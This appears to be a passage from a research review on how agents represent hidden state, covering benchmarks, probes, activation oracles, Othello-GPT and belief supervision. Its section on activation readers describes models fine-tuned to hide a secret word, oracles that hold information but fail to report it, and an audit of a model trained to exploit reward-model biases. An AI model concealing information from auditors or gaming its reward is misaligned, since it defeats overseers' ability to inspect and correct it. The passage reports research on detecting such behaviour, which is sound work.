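The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model predicted both outcomes correctly, for Code2World and then gWorld.

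| Model receives the screen, the action and | Files | Clipboard | Order | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| The full history | 2 / 14 | 51 / 46 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 |
| The labeled state | 85 / 93 | 100 / 98 | 84 / 84.5 | 95 / 100 |
| The recovered state | 80 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 71.5 / 68 | 81 / 86.5 |

The zeros in the first row follow from the design. With randomness switched off, a model that receives the same request twice gives the same answer twice, and one of the two must be wrong. This row confirms that the pairs match, but it is not evidence of how good the models are.

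The second row is more informative because the full history leaves nothing out. In the theorem's terms, all the remaining error comes from the model failing to use that history. More context alone does not solve the problem if a model has learned to predict from a single screen.

With the recovered state, the averages over the four families are 79.4% and 80.6%. The first figure is Code2World's, which succeeded on 635 of 800 pairs. The study's breakdown implies that in 110 of its 165 failures, the recovered state was wrong for at least one of the two runs. In the other 55, the world model failed even though the recovered state was right for both runs.

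The recovered state was exactly right for about 85% of single runs with long histories or distracting events, but for only 80% when the researchers switched to unfamiliar apps.

### Rules that work out the answer first

Fixed rules between the schema and the model produce much of the result in the bottom two rows of the table, so those rows are weaker evidence than they seem that a world model can use a good list of variables. For example, if a timer has 300 seconds left and the action is to wait 360 seconds, the rules determine that the timer has gone off and specify a notification containing "Clock", "Time's up" and "Stop". The world model only has to draw that notification.

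The researchers measured the effect of these rules for files and timers, using a separate recovery model for each family. With the recovered state alone, the world models got between 0% and 12.5% of pairs right. Stating the outcome as well raised the best score only to 14.5%, and adding a description of the screen raised it to 40.5%. With the full instructions, tailored to each world model, all scores were between 78.5% and 88.5%.

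The experiment is therefore better evidence for the schema than for the world models' ability to use it. The rules use only the schema's values, the action, and task details such as which folder the agent is searching, so they could not have produced the right outcomes if the schema had lacked the necessary information. But the designers built each pair so that its outcome would depend on a variable they had labeled, which makes a high score less surprising.

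### Ordinary phone tasks

AndroidWorld is a set of 116 general phone tasks. In this test, an agent proposes actions, Code2World draws the screen that would follow each one, and the agent picks an action. GPT-5.4 completed 56.0% of the tasks alone, 58.6% with Code2World, and 60.3% when Code2World also received the recovered state. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B completed 41.4%, 44.8%, and 47.4% in the same three settings.

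The recovered state thus added two successful tasks for GPT-5.4 (1.7 percentage points) and three for Qwen (2.6 points). The study also reports these as relative gains of 66% and 75%, but those percentages are relative to the three and four tasks that Code2World had added by itself. Qwen's three extra successes all involved files, and it lost none of its earlier ones. Even if the recovered state had no effect, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

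AndroidWorld was not designed to test hidden state, so any benefit appears smaller there. The strict pairs show that screens can omit decisive information, but not how often this matters in normal use.

### Gaps outside the four families

Adding more clipboard pairs would not reveal a fifth kind of hidden state. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), which tests agents on desktop computers, has a wider list, but it is also limited to what its designers thought of. Besides files and the clipboard, it includes which window has focus, what the user has selected, unsaved changes, and whether a program has frozen.

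*The GUI Is Not the State* also defines sufficiency only one action ahead. From the home screen, no single tap reveals whether a file has moved, so a schema that omits the file has no deficit there. The gap appears a few actions later, when the agent opens the folder. A strict pair avoids this by stopping at a screen where one action reveals the difference, but only someone who already suspects the variable would know where to stop.

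Statisticians can test whether the chosen variables are incomplete without first specifying what is missing. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) test whether older records help predict the next one once the current values of the chosen variables are known. They train one model to predict forwards in time and another to predict backwards. If the chosen variables are sufficient, the two models' errors should be unrelated. This holds even if only one of the models is accurate.

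The researchers tried the test on a simulated puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and listening indicates the wrong door 15% of the time. With at least 100 runs, the test nearly always detected that something was missing, even when the variables covered the last seven steps. After they added the tiger's true location to the data, it did so only about as often as expected by chance. A designer could check a proposed variable in the same way.

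Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, reports results from this test and a newer one on eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The variables were blood glucose, calories and exercise in the past hour, and the action was the insulin dose. Both tests found one, two or three hours of these variables insufficient, but did not find four hours insufficient. With only six patients, the tests may have been unable to detect a smaller gap at four hours.

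Such tests are hard to apply to an agent with a camera. Shi notes that they become much harder with many continuous variables, and a single image has thousands or millions of them. The 2020 method also assumes that whoever chose the recorded actions relied only on the listed variables, an assumption that fails for an agent with a memory.

### Strict pairs in a kitchen

A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so a physical strict pair needs a looser match. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows two observations to differ by a set tolerance, provided that the hidden states and the best actions differ. In one task type, a simulated robot must repeat an operation a given number of times, and the scene can look much the same after each repetition. The definition identifies what a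 robot must remember to act well, because it requires different best actions rather than different outcomes. The paper's own system, which has a memory, completed 62.9% of attempts, against 51.2% for the best earlier system. But a robot can also fail by dropping a block, so these scores do not isolate hidden state as the phone pairs do.

*IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a vision model to check how similar its simulated scenes were. In one scene, a robot holds a slice of bread that it should either put in a pan or return to a plate, depending on what it has just done. For each image from such ambiguous moments, the study found the five most similar images, and 49.7% of these called for a different continuation. The vision model's features can therefore hardly separate the cases. The image may still contain the answer, because another model might detect a crumb or a shadow.

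Two runs can be matched more closely when they differ in weight. *IMBench* (2026) includes three cubes that look identical but weigh 50, 100 and 200 grams, which a robot can tell apart only by lifting them. In a strict pair, the robot would lift a light cube in one run and a heavy one in the other, put it down, and prepare to lift it again. The camera would show the same scene both times, but the force on the robot's wrist would differ as soon as it lifted the cube again.

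No software can read out the contents of a real cupboard, but an experimenter who arranges the scene knows what is inside. *MemoryVAM* (Jiang, Yu et al., 2026) used this approach in a shell game, where a real robot had to lift the cup hiding a toy, whether or not someone had swapped the cups. Similarly, a person could put the mug in cupboard 3 in one run and cupboard 4 in the other while the robot watched, close the doors, and have the robot open cupboard 3 in both runs. The person should repeat both runs in random order, because if daylight happened to change with the mug's position, it would reveal where the mug was.

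Ownership is harder to test. Suppose a housemate has told the robot in one run that the blue mug is for guests, and in the other run that it is private. In both runs, the robot then hands the mug to a guest. The runs form a strict pair only if the housemate objects aloud in the second.

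## Asking questions instead of fixing a list

Some researchers have tried to do without a fixed schema rather than test one for gaps. They either train summaries or readers to answer questions, or derive variables from an agent's skills and mistakes.

### A summary that can answer questions

Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptive History Representations*, begin with a set of questions instead of a set of states. For a history h and a question q, an answer function ν(h, q) gives a probability distribution over answers, since the history may not settle the question. A set of questions is sufficient for a purpose, such as predicting how much reward a policy will earn, if the answers together contain everything in the history that matters for it. A *descriptive history representation* is a summary E(h) from which a second function, ν_A, can give the same answers:

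$$\nu_A(E(h), q) = \nu(h, q) \quad \text{for every sufficient question } q.$$

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such a summary is itself sufficient for the purpose. Their proof assumes that the summary also determines which questions are sufficient. This always holds when the questions are the same for every history.

A belief state is the special case with one question per state, "is this the true state?", each answered with a probability. For the mug, that means four questions. Predictive state representations are another special case, with one question per core test. But questions can also be in ordinary language and have open-ended answers. A designer could ask "would anyone mind if a guest used this mug?" without first deciding what values a variable called "ownership" should have.

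The training loop has four main parts:

1. A decision-maker acts, seeing only the current summary, and the program records the whole run.
2. The program cuts the run at some step into a history and the future that followed. A question generator sees both, writes questions and takes the answers from the future.
3. An encoder, which sees only the history, writes the summary.
4. An answerer, which sees only the summary and a question, predicts the answer.

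Training maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,V(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\text{recorded answers}, \text{predicted answers}),$$

where V(π) is the expected reward, D measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are, and λ sets the balance. A further network learns to tell recorded answers from predicted ones, which provides an estimate of D. The encoder's reward combines the two terms, so it has to write summaries that are useful for both acting and answering.

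The answers come from what happened later, so nobody needs a log of the hidden state. But the limits of hindsight labels still apply. For example, a film database can show whether a viewer preferred one film to another only if the viewer rated both.

### Profiles of film viewers and shoppers

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and on Amazon ratings and reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. A language model read ten of a user's past interactions and wrote a profile of at most 256 tokens. Five questions asked which of two items the user would prefer, and the answers came from the user's later ratings. For Amazon, a sixth question asked for the review the user would write of a given product.

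The table shows results for each model before and after training. Accuracy is the share of preferences predicted correctly, and the recommendation reward is the user's real rating of the recommended item, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Model | Film accuracy | Film reward | Shopping accuracy | Shopping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma V3 4B | 37% → 74% | 0.61 → 0.79 | 34% → 71% | 0.54 → 0.83 |
| Gemma V3 12B | 58% → 84% | 0.64 → 0.93 | 67% → 75% | 0.78 → 0.84 |
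| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62% → 82% | 0.68 → 0.92 | 69% → 74% | 0.80 → 0.86 |

The smallest model's gains probably overstate how much its profiles improved. Its accuracy started well below the 50% expected from random guessing, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the required format, which the training penalized. For the two larger models, shopping accuracy rose by only five to eight points, and each figure has a four-point margin of error.

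The untrained baseline also makes it hard to tell how much the questions contributed, because the trained models learned from recommendation rewards as well. The best evidence that the questions helped is that the film reward generally rose as the researchers used more of them.

The questions in these experiments came from fixed templates with slots for the items. Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of questions defines what the summary captures, and they compare choosing them to designing a reward function. Training a profile to rank pairs of shirts does little to make it record that the shopper was buying them for someone else.

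### Questions about another model's activations

Researchers can also train a second model to read the activations of an existing model and answer questions about it. Unlike a probe, the second model accepts any question in ordinary language.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) added instructions to a language model's prompts, had GPT write questions and answers about those instructions, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer the questions from the original model's activations. The true answers were therefore known, but only for things a researcher could put in a prompt.

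*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) expanded the training to about a million examples. It kept the questions about instructions and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive. It also trained the reader to predict the words before or after the passage that produced the activations, which needs no human labels.

They then tested these "oracles" on questions quite unlike those used in training. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, yet they named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. On three of four such auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier technique. The researchers could easily check the answers because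 they already knew the secrets, but an auditor of an ordinary model would not know them.

We may still learn nothing about the model under study from a correct answer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared a reader trained on LatentQA with a plain language model that received the original text and no activations. Both averaged 64% with Llama on questions about facts such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues then taught the target model about invented people with invented attributes, and the reader scored zero. When they taught the reader about such people instead, it answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, even though the target had never learned the answers. Some of those may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten values.

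Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test, giving each imaginary person a random set of real attributes so that they couldn't be guessed from the name. The accuracy of open-weight models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So some of the information does come from the activations, but most answers were wrong. The oracles weren't trained to express uncertainty and often answered when they had little information.

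Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that the activations often don't contain the answers to LatentQA's questions, so training on those questions encourages vague answers and guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The answers come from what the model wrote in the second part. On a benchmark where chance scores 0, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change, and the full set of changes raised it to 0.435.

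The improved oracles still guess often, so Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were 46.6% accurate. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

Asking the right question doesn't guarantee an answer either. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a particular word, such as "leaf". In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. A probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but didn't report it. An auditor who gets no answer therefore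 can't conclude that the model lacks the variable. Readers trained on human answers may also learn to say what a person would believe, which is called the reporter problem.

### Explanations without a question

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use open-ended descriptions instead of questions. One language model describes an activation in a few paragraphs, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first model's reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

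This method can reveal things that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them there. They also found that rewording a question could change question-answering oracles' scores by ten points.

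The descriptions are harder to check than answers to specific questions. They often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, or when they recur over several words. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, much as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example in which one system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

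Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do have causal evidence for some descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was going to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activation and used the difference to steer the model, which then switched its rhyme about half the time. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make checking easier by reconstructing the source text from the activation and having a separate model answer questions about that text. An auditor can read the reconstructed text, but anything the original model represents beyond the text may be lost.

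Researchers must still decide which activations to describe. In an audit of a model trained to exploit known biases in its reward system, descriptions of activations from a layer just before the middle mentioned those biases as a known phenomenon, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the phenomenon.

### Variables from skills and from failed predictions

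A designer can start from what the agent can do instead of asking people what matters. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) derives variables from an agent's skills, such as opening a door or grasping a mug. Each skill works only from certain situations and leaves the agent in certain others. A plan is sure to work if each skill can only leave the agent in situations where the next skill works. Symbols for these two sets of situations for each skill are therefore enough to judge any plan built from the skills.

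In the kitchen, grasping the mug might require a symbol meaning "the door is open wide enough for the arm". The arm's success or failure determines the threshold, so nobody has to pick one such as iGibson's 5%. No symbol would represent the mug's owner, because the robot can grasp anyone's mug. If engineers counted a handover as successful only when nobody objected, ownership would affect whether the handover succeeded.

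Another approach is to begin with provisional variables and change them when they fail. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) applies this to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an agent must work out the objects, the rules and the goal from pixels and rewards. The system keeps notes in English, a table of what each action has done to each type of object, and a Python program that predicts the next state. When a prediction fails, the system stops its current plan and a language model revises the program, including the part that divides the screen into objects.

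The table helps to locate missing variables. The games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object in the same context has different effects, the description must be leaving something out. For each such combination, the system estimates the probability of an effect e as

$$\hat q(e) = \frac{1 + \text{times } e \text{ occurred}}{m + n},$$

where m is the number of possible effects and n the number of trials. It then multiplies n by the entropy of these probabilities, scaled so that the maximum is 1, and looks for a new distinction where the result is largest. Suppose a cupboard door has opened on six attempts and stayed shut on four. The probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12, and the score is 9.8. If a child lock was off in all six successes and on in all four failures, dividing the attempts by the lock reduces the total to 5.9, so the lock is worth adding as a variable.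 What remains reflects the small number of trials.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the system cleared 20 of 25 games. It raised the model's score for efficiency relative to human players from 1.5% to 78.4%, and removing the table lowered that score by 20 points. Real doors sometimes stick for reasons a robot couldn't discover, so mixed outcomes in a kitchen would be weaker evidence of a missing variable than in a game. The system also checks its predictions only for selected features of the next state, so errors in other features don't lead to a revision.

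### What still has to be chosen

Someone still has to make a choice in each of these methods, but what they choose varies, and some choices are easier to defend than others. One advantage of questions is that the people affected can propose them and argue about them. A householder can say "I'd want to know whose mug it is" without knowing anything about state variables. Questions are also easier to change than a schema. Adding a slot to MultiWOZ would mean labeling its conversations again, whereas the records may already contain the answer to a new question about the future. An auditor can ask an activation reader a new question without retraining the agent, but would still have to work out how far to trust the answer.

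Skills are a good basis when the purpose is performance, because engineers have to build them anyway and can measure whether they work. Prediction errors are most useful when failures are frequent and do little harm. For example, Uber might have discovered before the Tempe crash that its system lacked a pedestrian goal by collecting failed path forecasts. Prediction errors are much less useful for a variable that first matters in an accident.

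All of these methods can still miss a variable such as the mug's owner if nobody asks about it, no skill depends on it and no forecast fails because of it. Tennenholtz and colleagues proposed but did not test a question generator that searches for questions the summary answers badly. It could find omissions that people had missed, but only where the records contain an answer. Reading the robot's activations without starting from a question wouldn't reveal the owner either if the robot never learned whose mug it was.

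## When the agent's own variables differ from the designer's

An agent can learn what its designers care about but store it in variables that don't match theirs. It may use another coordinate system, divide situations more coarsely or more finely than the schema does, blend several named variables into one, or rely on something nobody has a name for. Some of these differences only make the agent's beliefs harder to read, but others mean that a belief target requires something the agent has never computed or has no use for.

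### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The best-studied example is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as C4, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

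Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, always misclassified more than 20%. The researchers concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by relabelling each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. Adding the probes' "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations also changed which moves the network predicted, as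 though a disc had changed sides.

For anyone who knows whose turn it is, the two schemas contain the same information. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

$$c = m \times t.$$

A linear probe can't multiply m by t, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The direction in the activations that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights can't work for both turns. The network probably uses m because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", so it can use one set of calculations for both.

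The 75% score for black and white was also less impressive than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted each square without using the network, from a summary of which squares had been played, by whom and how recently. The summary leaves out every change of color, yet its predictions were right about 80% of the time. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it offered no evidence that the network tracked color changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the summary's score and a perfect one. A designer who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have missed nearly everything the network encoded about the board.

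A difference in coordinates can be easy to correct once someone has found it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions that represented a given square in the two games were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means identical directions). Rotating one set to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure on random directions gave 0.68. A new linear probe would learn such a rotation automatically, but it could not have learned "mine" and "yours" from black-and-white labels, because someone first had to think of taking the turn into account.

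### Coarser and finer than the board

Even when a probe can read the board from a network, the network may not treat each board as a separate state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuning a network on a small number of labeled games, and looking at its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many random labelings. If the network's states are boards, two games that reach the same board should always get the same prediction, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones.

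A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on move prediction therefore made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same. It did this most with boards that had the same legal next moves. Networks fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board often got some squares wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

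Grouping boards by their legal next moves is coarser than tracking the full board, and it suits a network that only has to predict one move at a time. Two boards with the same legal moves can lead to different legal moves later, so they are different predictive states. But a transformer can reread the entire game before each prediction, which may be why it doesn't need to distinguish them.

The probe and fine-tuning results are compatible. A probe trained on many labeled positions can find a distinction that the network makes little use of, while fine-tuning on a few examples shows which distinctions the network most readily generalizes from. In related work, Nanda and colleagues had found that from about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, so those predictions may not have depended on the whole board.

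A network can also distinguish between states that the schema treats as the same. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vafa and others with a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The model predicted a certain move after one opening but rejected it after another opening that led to the same board. This is an error if the aim is to predict legal moves, which don't depend on how the players reached the board. It could make sense if the aim is to predict what human players will do, because the opening may reveal something about their style. Supervising the board would not remove the extra distinction, because a belief loss rewards a network for making the board readable but doesn't penalize it for also remembering the opening.

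### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To see what law the network was using, they ran a program that searches for a formula to fit its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

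*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so at the start of training two neighboring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stabilize the network's long forecasts. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

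| Positions visible | R² for the shape of the orbit | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network represented the planet's elliptical orbit, much as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, but with only two it represented the force. The world and the training objective were the same in both cases, so the architecture determined which variables were easiest to read.

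An R² of 0.9 also doesn't mean the force was missing. In this simplified setup, with one planet and a fixed sun, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input, so a good enough nonlinear probe could always calculate it. The linear probe tests whether the network has already computed the force in a form that later layers can easily use.

It isn't obvious which set of variables a designer should supervise. The network that saw 100 positions made more accurate forecasts, so a belief loss on the force would train it towards variables it doesn't need for accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network using forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

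### Blends and variables without names

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), a well-known robotics system, used a learned combination of physical variables as its belief target. It was designed to let a four-legged robot adjust its walk to slippery ground, a heavy load or weak motors, none of which the robot could measure directly. The simulator logged 17 such parameters. One network learned to compress them into eight numbers while a walking policy learned to use those numbers, so reward determined which information the eight numbers kept. A second network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's recent movements and commands, which are also available on a real robot.

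For comparison, they trained a version to estimate the 17 physical parameters instead. In simulation, it succeeded in a little over half of its trials, while the version that estimated the learned summary succeeded in nearly three-quarters. A policy that received the true summary did only slightly better. The physical parameters were harder to estimate, probably because different combinations have much the same effect on the robot's movement. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors can both make a leg sag, and the policy only has to determine how much harder to push. The disadvantage of the learned summary is that a person can't tell directly from its eight numbers whether the robot is overloaded.

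Networks can also learn a belief state that no one trained them to represent. If a process has three hidden states, a belief about them consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each new observation moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and for some processes the reachable points form a fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only to predict the next token of such a process, and found that a linear map from the activations reproduced the fractal. According to Cao and colleagues, later work showed that the network computes the point by adding up small corrections from each earlier token.

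In that experiment, the network's variables almost exactly matched the targets a belief head would have been given. But the researchers could check this only because they had written the process and knew its three states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) went on to use processes that no model with a finite number of ordinary hidden states can generate, but that a model using the mathematics of quantum states can generate with only a few dimensions. Networks trained on these processes learned the compact representation.

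Like the rank-3 system mentioned earlier, these processes have no finite list of hidden states for a designer to write down, yet the network needs only a few numbers. These numbers might be expressible as predictions about future observations, but they aren't probabilities that something is true now. Nobody has shown that an agent in a kitchen or on a road uses variables of this kind.

### What belief supervision does to the agent

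A belief loss makes the supervised variable easier to read from the layers that the policy shares, but only the reward directly changes how the policy uses it. The policy may come to rely on the variable, or the variable may remain readable without affecting what the agent does. The belief loss and the policy loss may also compete for the network's capacity.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) measured how much supervision helps when designers know the right variable. In one family of tasks, a stream of digits forms a binary number. The agent chooses about half of the digits, and the rest are random. It earns a reward only if the final number is divisible by k. To choose well, it has to track the hidden state, which is the remainder when the number so far is divided by k. The digits determine this remainder exactly, so the agent has to calculate and remember but has no uncertainty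 to represent.

Allchin trained recurrent networks from reward alone and then with an extra loss for predicting the true remainder. For every k in the table, the same architecture could learn the remainder perfectly under direct supervision. The table gives rewards as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| k | Reward alone | Change with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
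| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

The extra loss added almost nothing for the two smallest values of k, where networks trained on reward alone learned most of the state. At k = 3, a probe could read the remainder about as well from a network trained on reward alone as from one trained with the extra loss. At k = 11, training on reward alone produced less than a third of the improvement over guessing that adding the extra loss did. Each figure averages only five training runs, and results varied widely on the harder tasks, so the fluctuations between k = 5 and k = 11 may be noise.

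The agents also used what supervision had taught them. In seven supervised networks, Allchin edited the activations to indicate a different state, and the agent switched to the matching action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size.

However, a readable variable doesn't guarantee good performance. In another task, the agent had to make the stream end in 1000. A probe could read the state well from a network trained on reward alone, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. The policy may still have used the state, but badly. In a similar task, edits to the state changed the agent's actions in three of five training runs and had no more effect than random edits in the other two.

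There is less evidence that belief losses compete with the policy for capacity. In Allchin's experiments, an extra loss for predicting the current digit did not help on two easy tasks and sometimes lowered the reward. Agent-BRACE won more Cooking games when trained without its rewards for accurate beliefs, which might also reflect competition. But when Chawla and colleagues trained one network on two versions of Othello, its predictions were only about half a percent worse than those of networks trained on one version. Competition may do little harm when a network has spare capacity and the variables have a lot in common.

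### When reward fails to teach the state

Allchin also found a way to predict, before training, where reward alone is likely to fail. Suppose a lamp has a single button that toggles it on and off. A robot that can't see the lamp has to keep track of every press, because no press makes the earlier ones irrelevant. If the lamp has separate "on" and "off" buttons, the robot only needs to remember which one was pressed last. The single-button lamp is a *permutation automaton*, a system in which no input takes two different states to the same next state.

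Networks trained on reward alone failed to learn the state adequately in 86 of 103 randomly generated permutation automata. They also failed in 20 of 50 other systems, so the absence of permutation structure does not guarantee success. Barcode checksums have this structure, and the agent failed to learn the state of one. Allchin extracted models from seven real process logs, including logs of loan applications and traffic fines. None of these models had permutation structure, and agents learned all seven.

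If the world occasionally reveals a variable, a designer may be able to get much of the benefit of supervision from a prediction loss, without naming the variable. For k = 5, Allchin added a symbol to each observation that revealed the true state one time in ten and was otherwise noise. Networks trained on reward alone then reached 90% of the best possible reward. Training them to predict the symbol as well raised this to 93%, and raised it from 61% to 80% on sequences much longer than those used in training.

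In all these experiments, the target suits the task by construction because the reward depends directly on the hidden state. In the random systems, only 2 of the 106 networks that failed to learn the state still earned at least 85% of the best possible reward, so there was rarely a good alternative set of variables. The walking robot had one, and the version trained towards the designer's physical parameters performed worse. Allchin's results support supervising a variable that the task requires and that networks don't learn from reward alone, but they don't show what happens when the schema's variables don't suit the task.

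### Must a capable agent know the designer's states?

Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in 2025 that anyone can recover an approximate model of the world from a sufficiently general agent by watching which goals it chooses to pursue. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. These results don't necessarily rule out serious mismatches between the agent's variables and the designer's.

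The method recovers one transition probability at a time. Suppose that when a robot pushes a cupboard door shut, the latch catches with probability p. A researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Beep first, and then have the latch catch at most k times in the next 20 pushes.
- Flash a light first, and then have the latch catch more than k times in the next 20 pushes.

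The robot can't influence the latch, so it should choose whichever outcome is more likely, and its first action shows which one it chose. If p is 0.35, the latch has a 42% chance of catching at most six times and a 60% chance of catching at most seven times. A perfect robot therefore flashes the light when k is 6 and beeps when k is 7. The researcher can infer from this switch that p is about 6/20 or 7/20. The error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pushes. The researcher can fill in the table of transition probabilities by repeating this for every state and action.

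The robot can be imperfect, but its probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For agents that act partly at random, Cifuentes requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise the robot could choose between beeping and flashing by tossing a coin, and we would learn nothing from its choices.

The theorem holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent can achieve them by moving at random until it has made enough pushes. A robot that can't sense the latch may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. It needs to know p only to decide whether to beep or flash.

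But the goals are stated in terms of the underlying states, so the researcher must already have words for "latched" and "unlatched". If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the conclusion can fail. Cifuentes points out that when all states look the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the agent's choices. The theorem therefore gives transition probabilities for states that someone has already listed, and can't be used to find those states.

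The proof also assumes that each transition between states described by the list has a fixed probability. The merged value "stored away" fails this condition, because the chance of finding the mug depended on how many searches had already failed. Even when the list meets the condition, the theorem concerns what the agent chooses, not how it stores what it knows, so a network that represents a board as "mine" and "yours" could pass every test stated in terms of "black" and "white".

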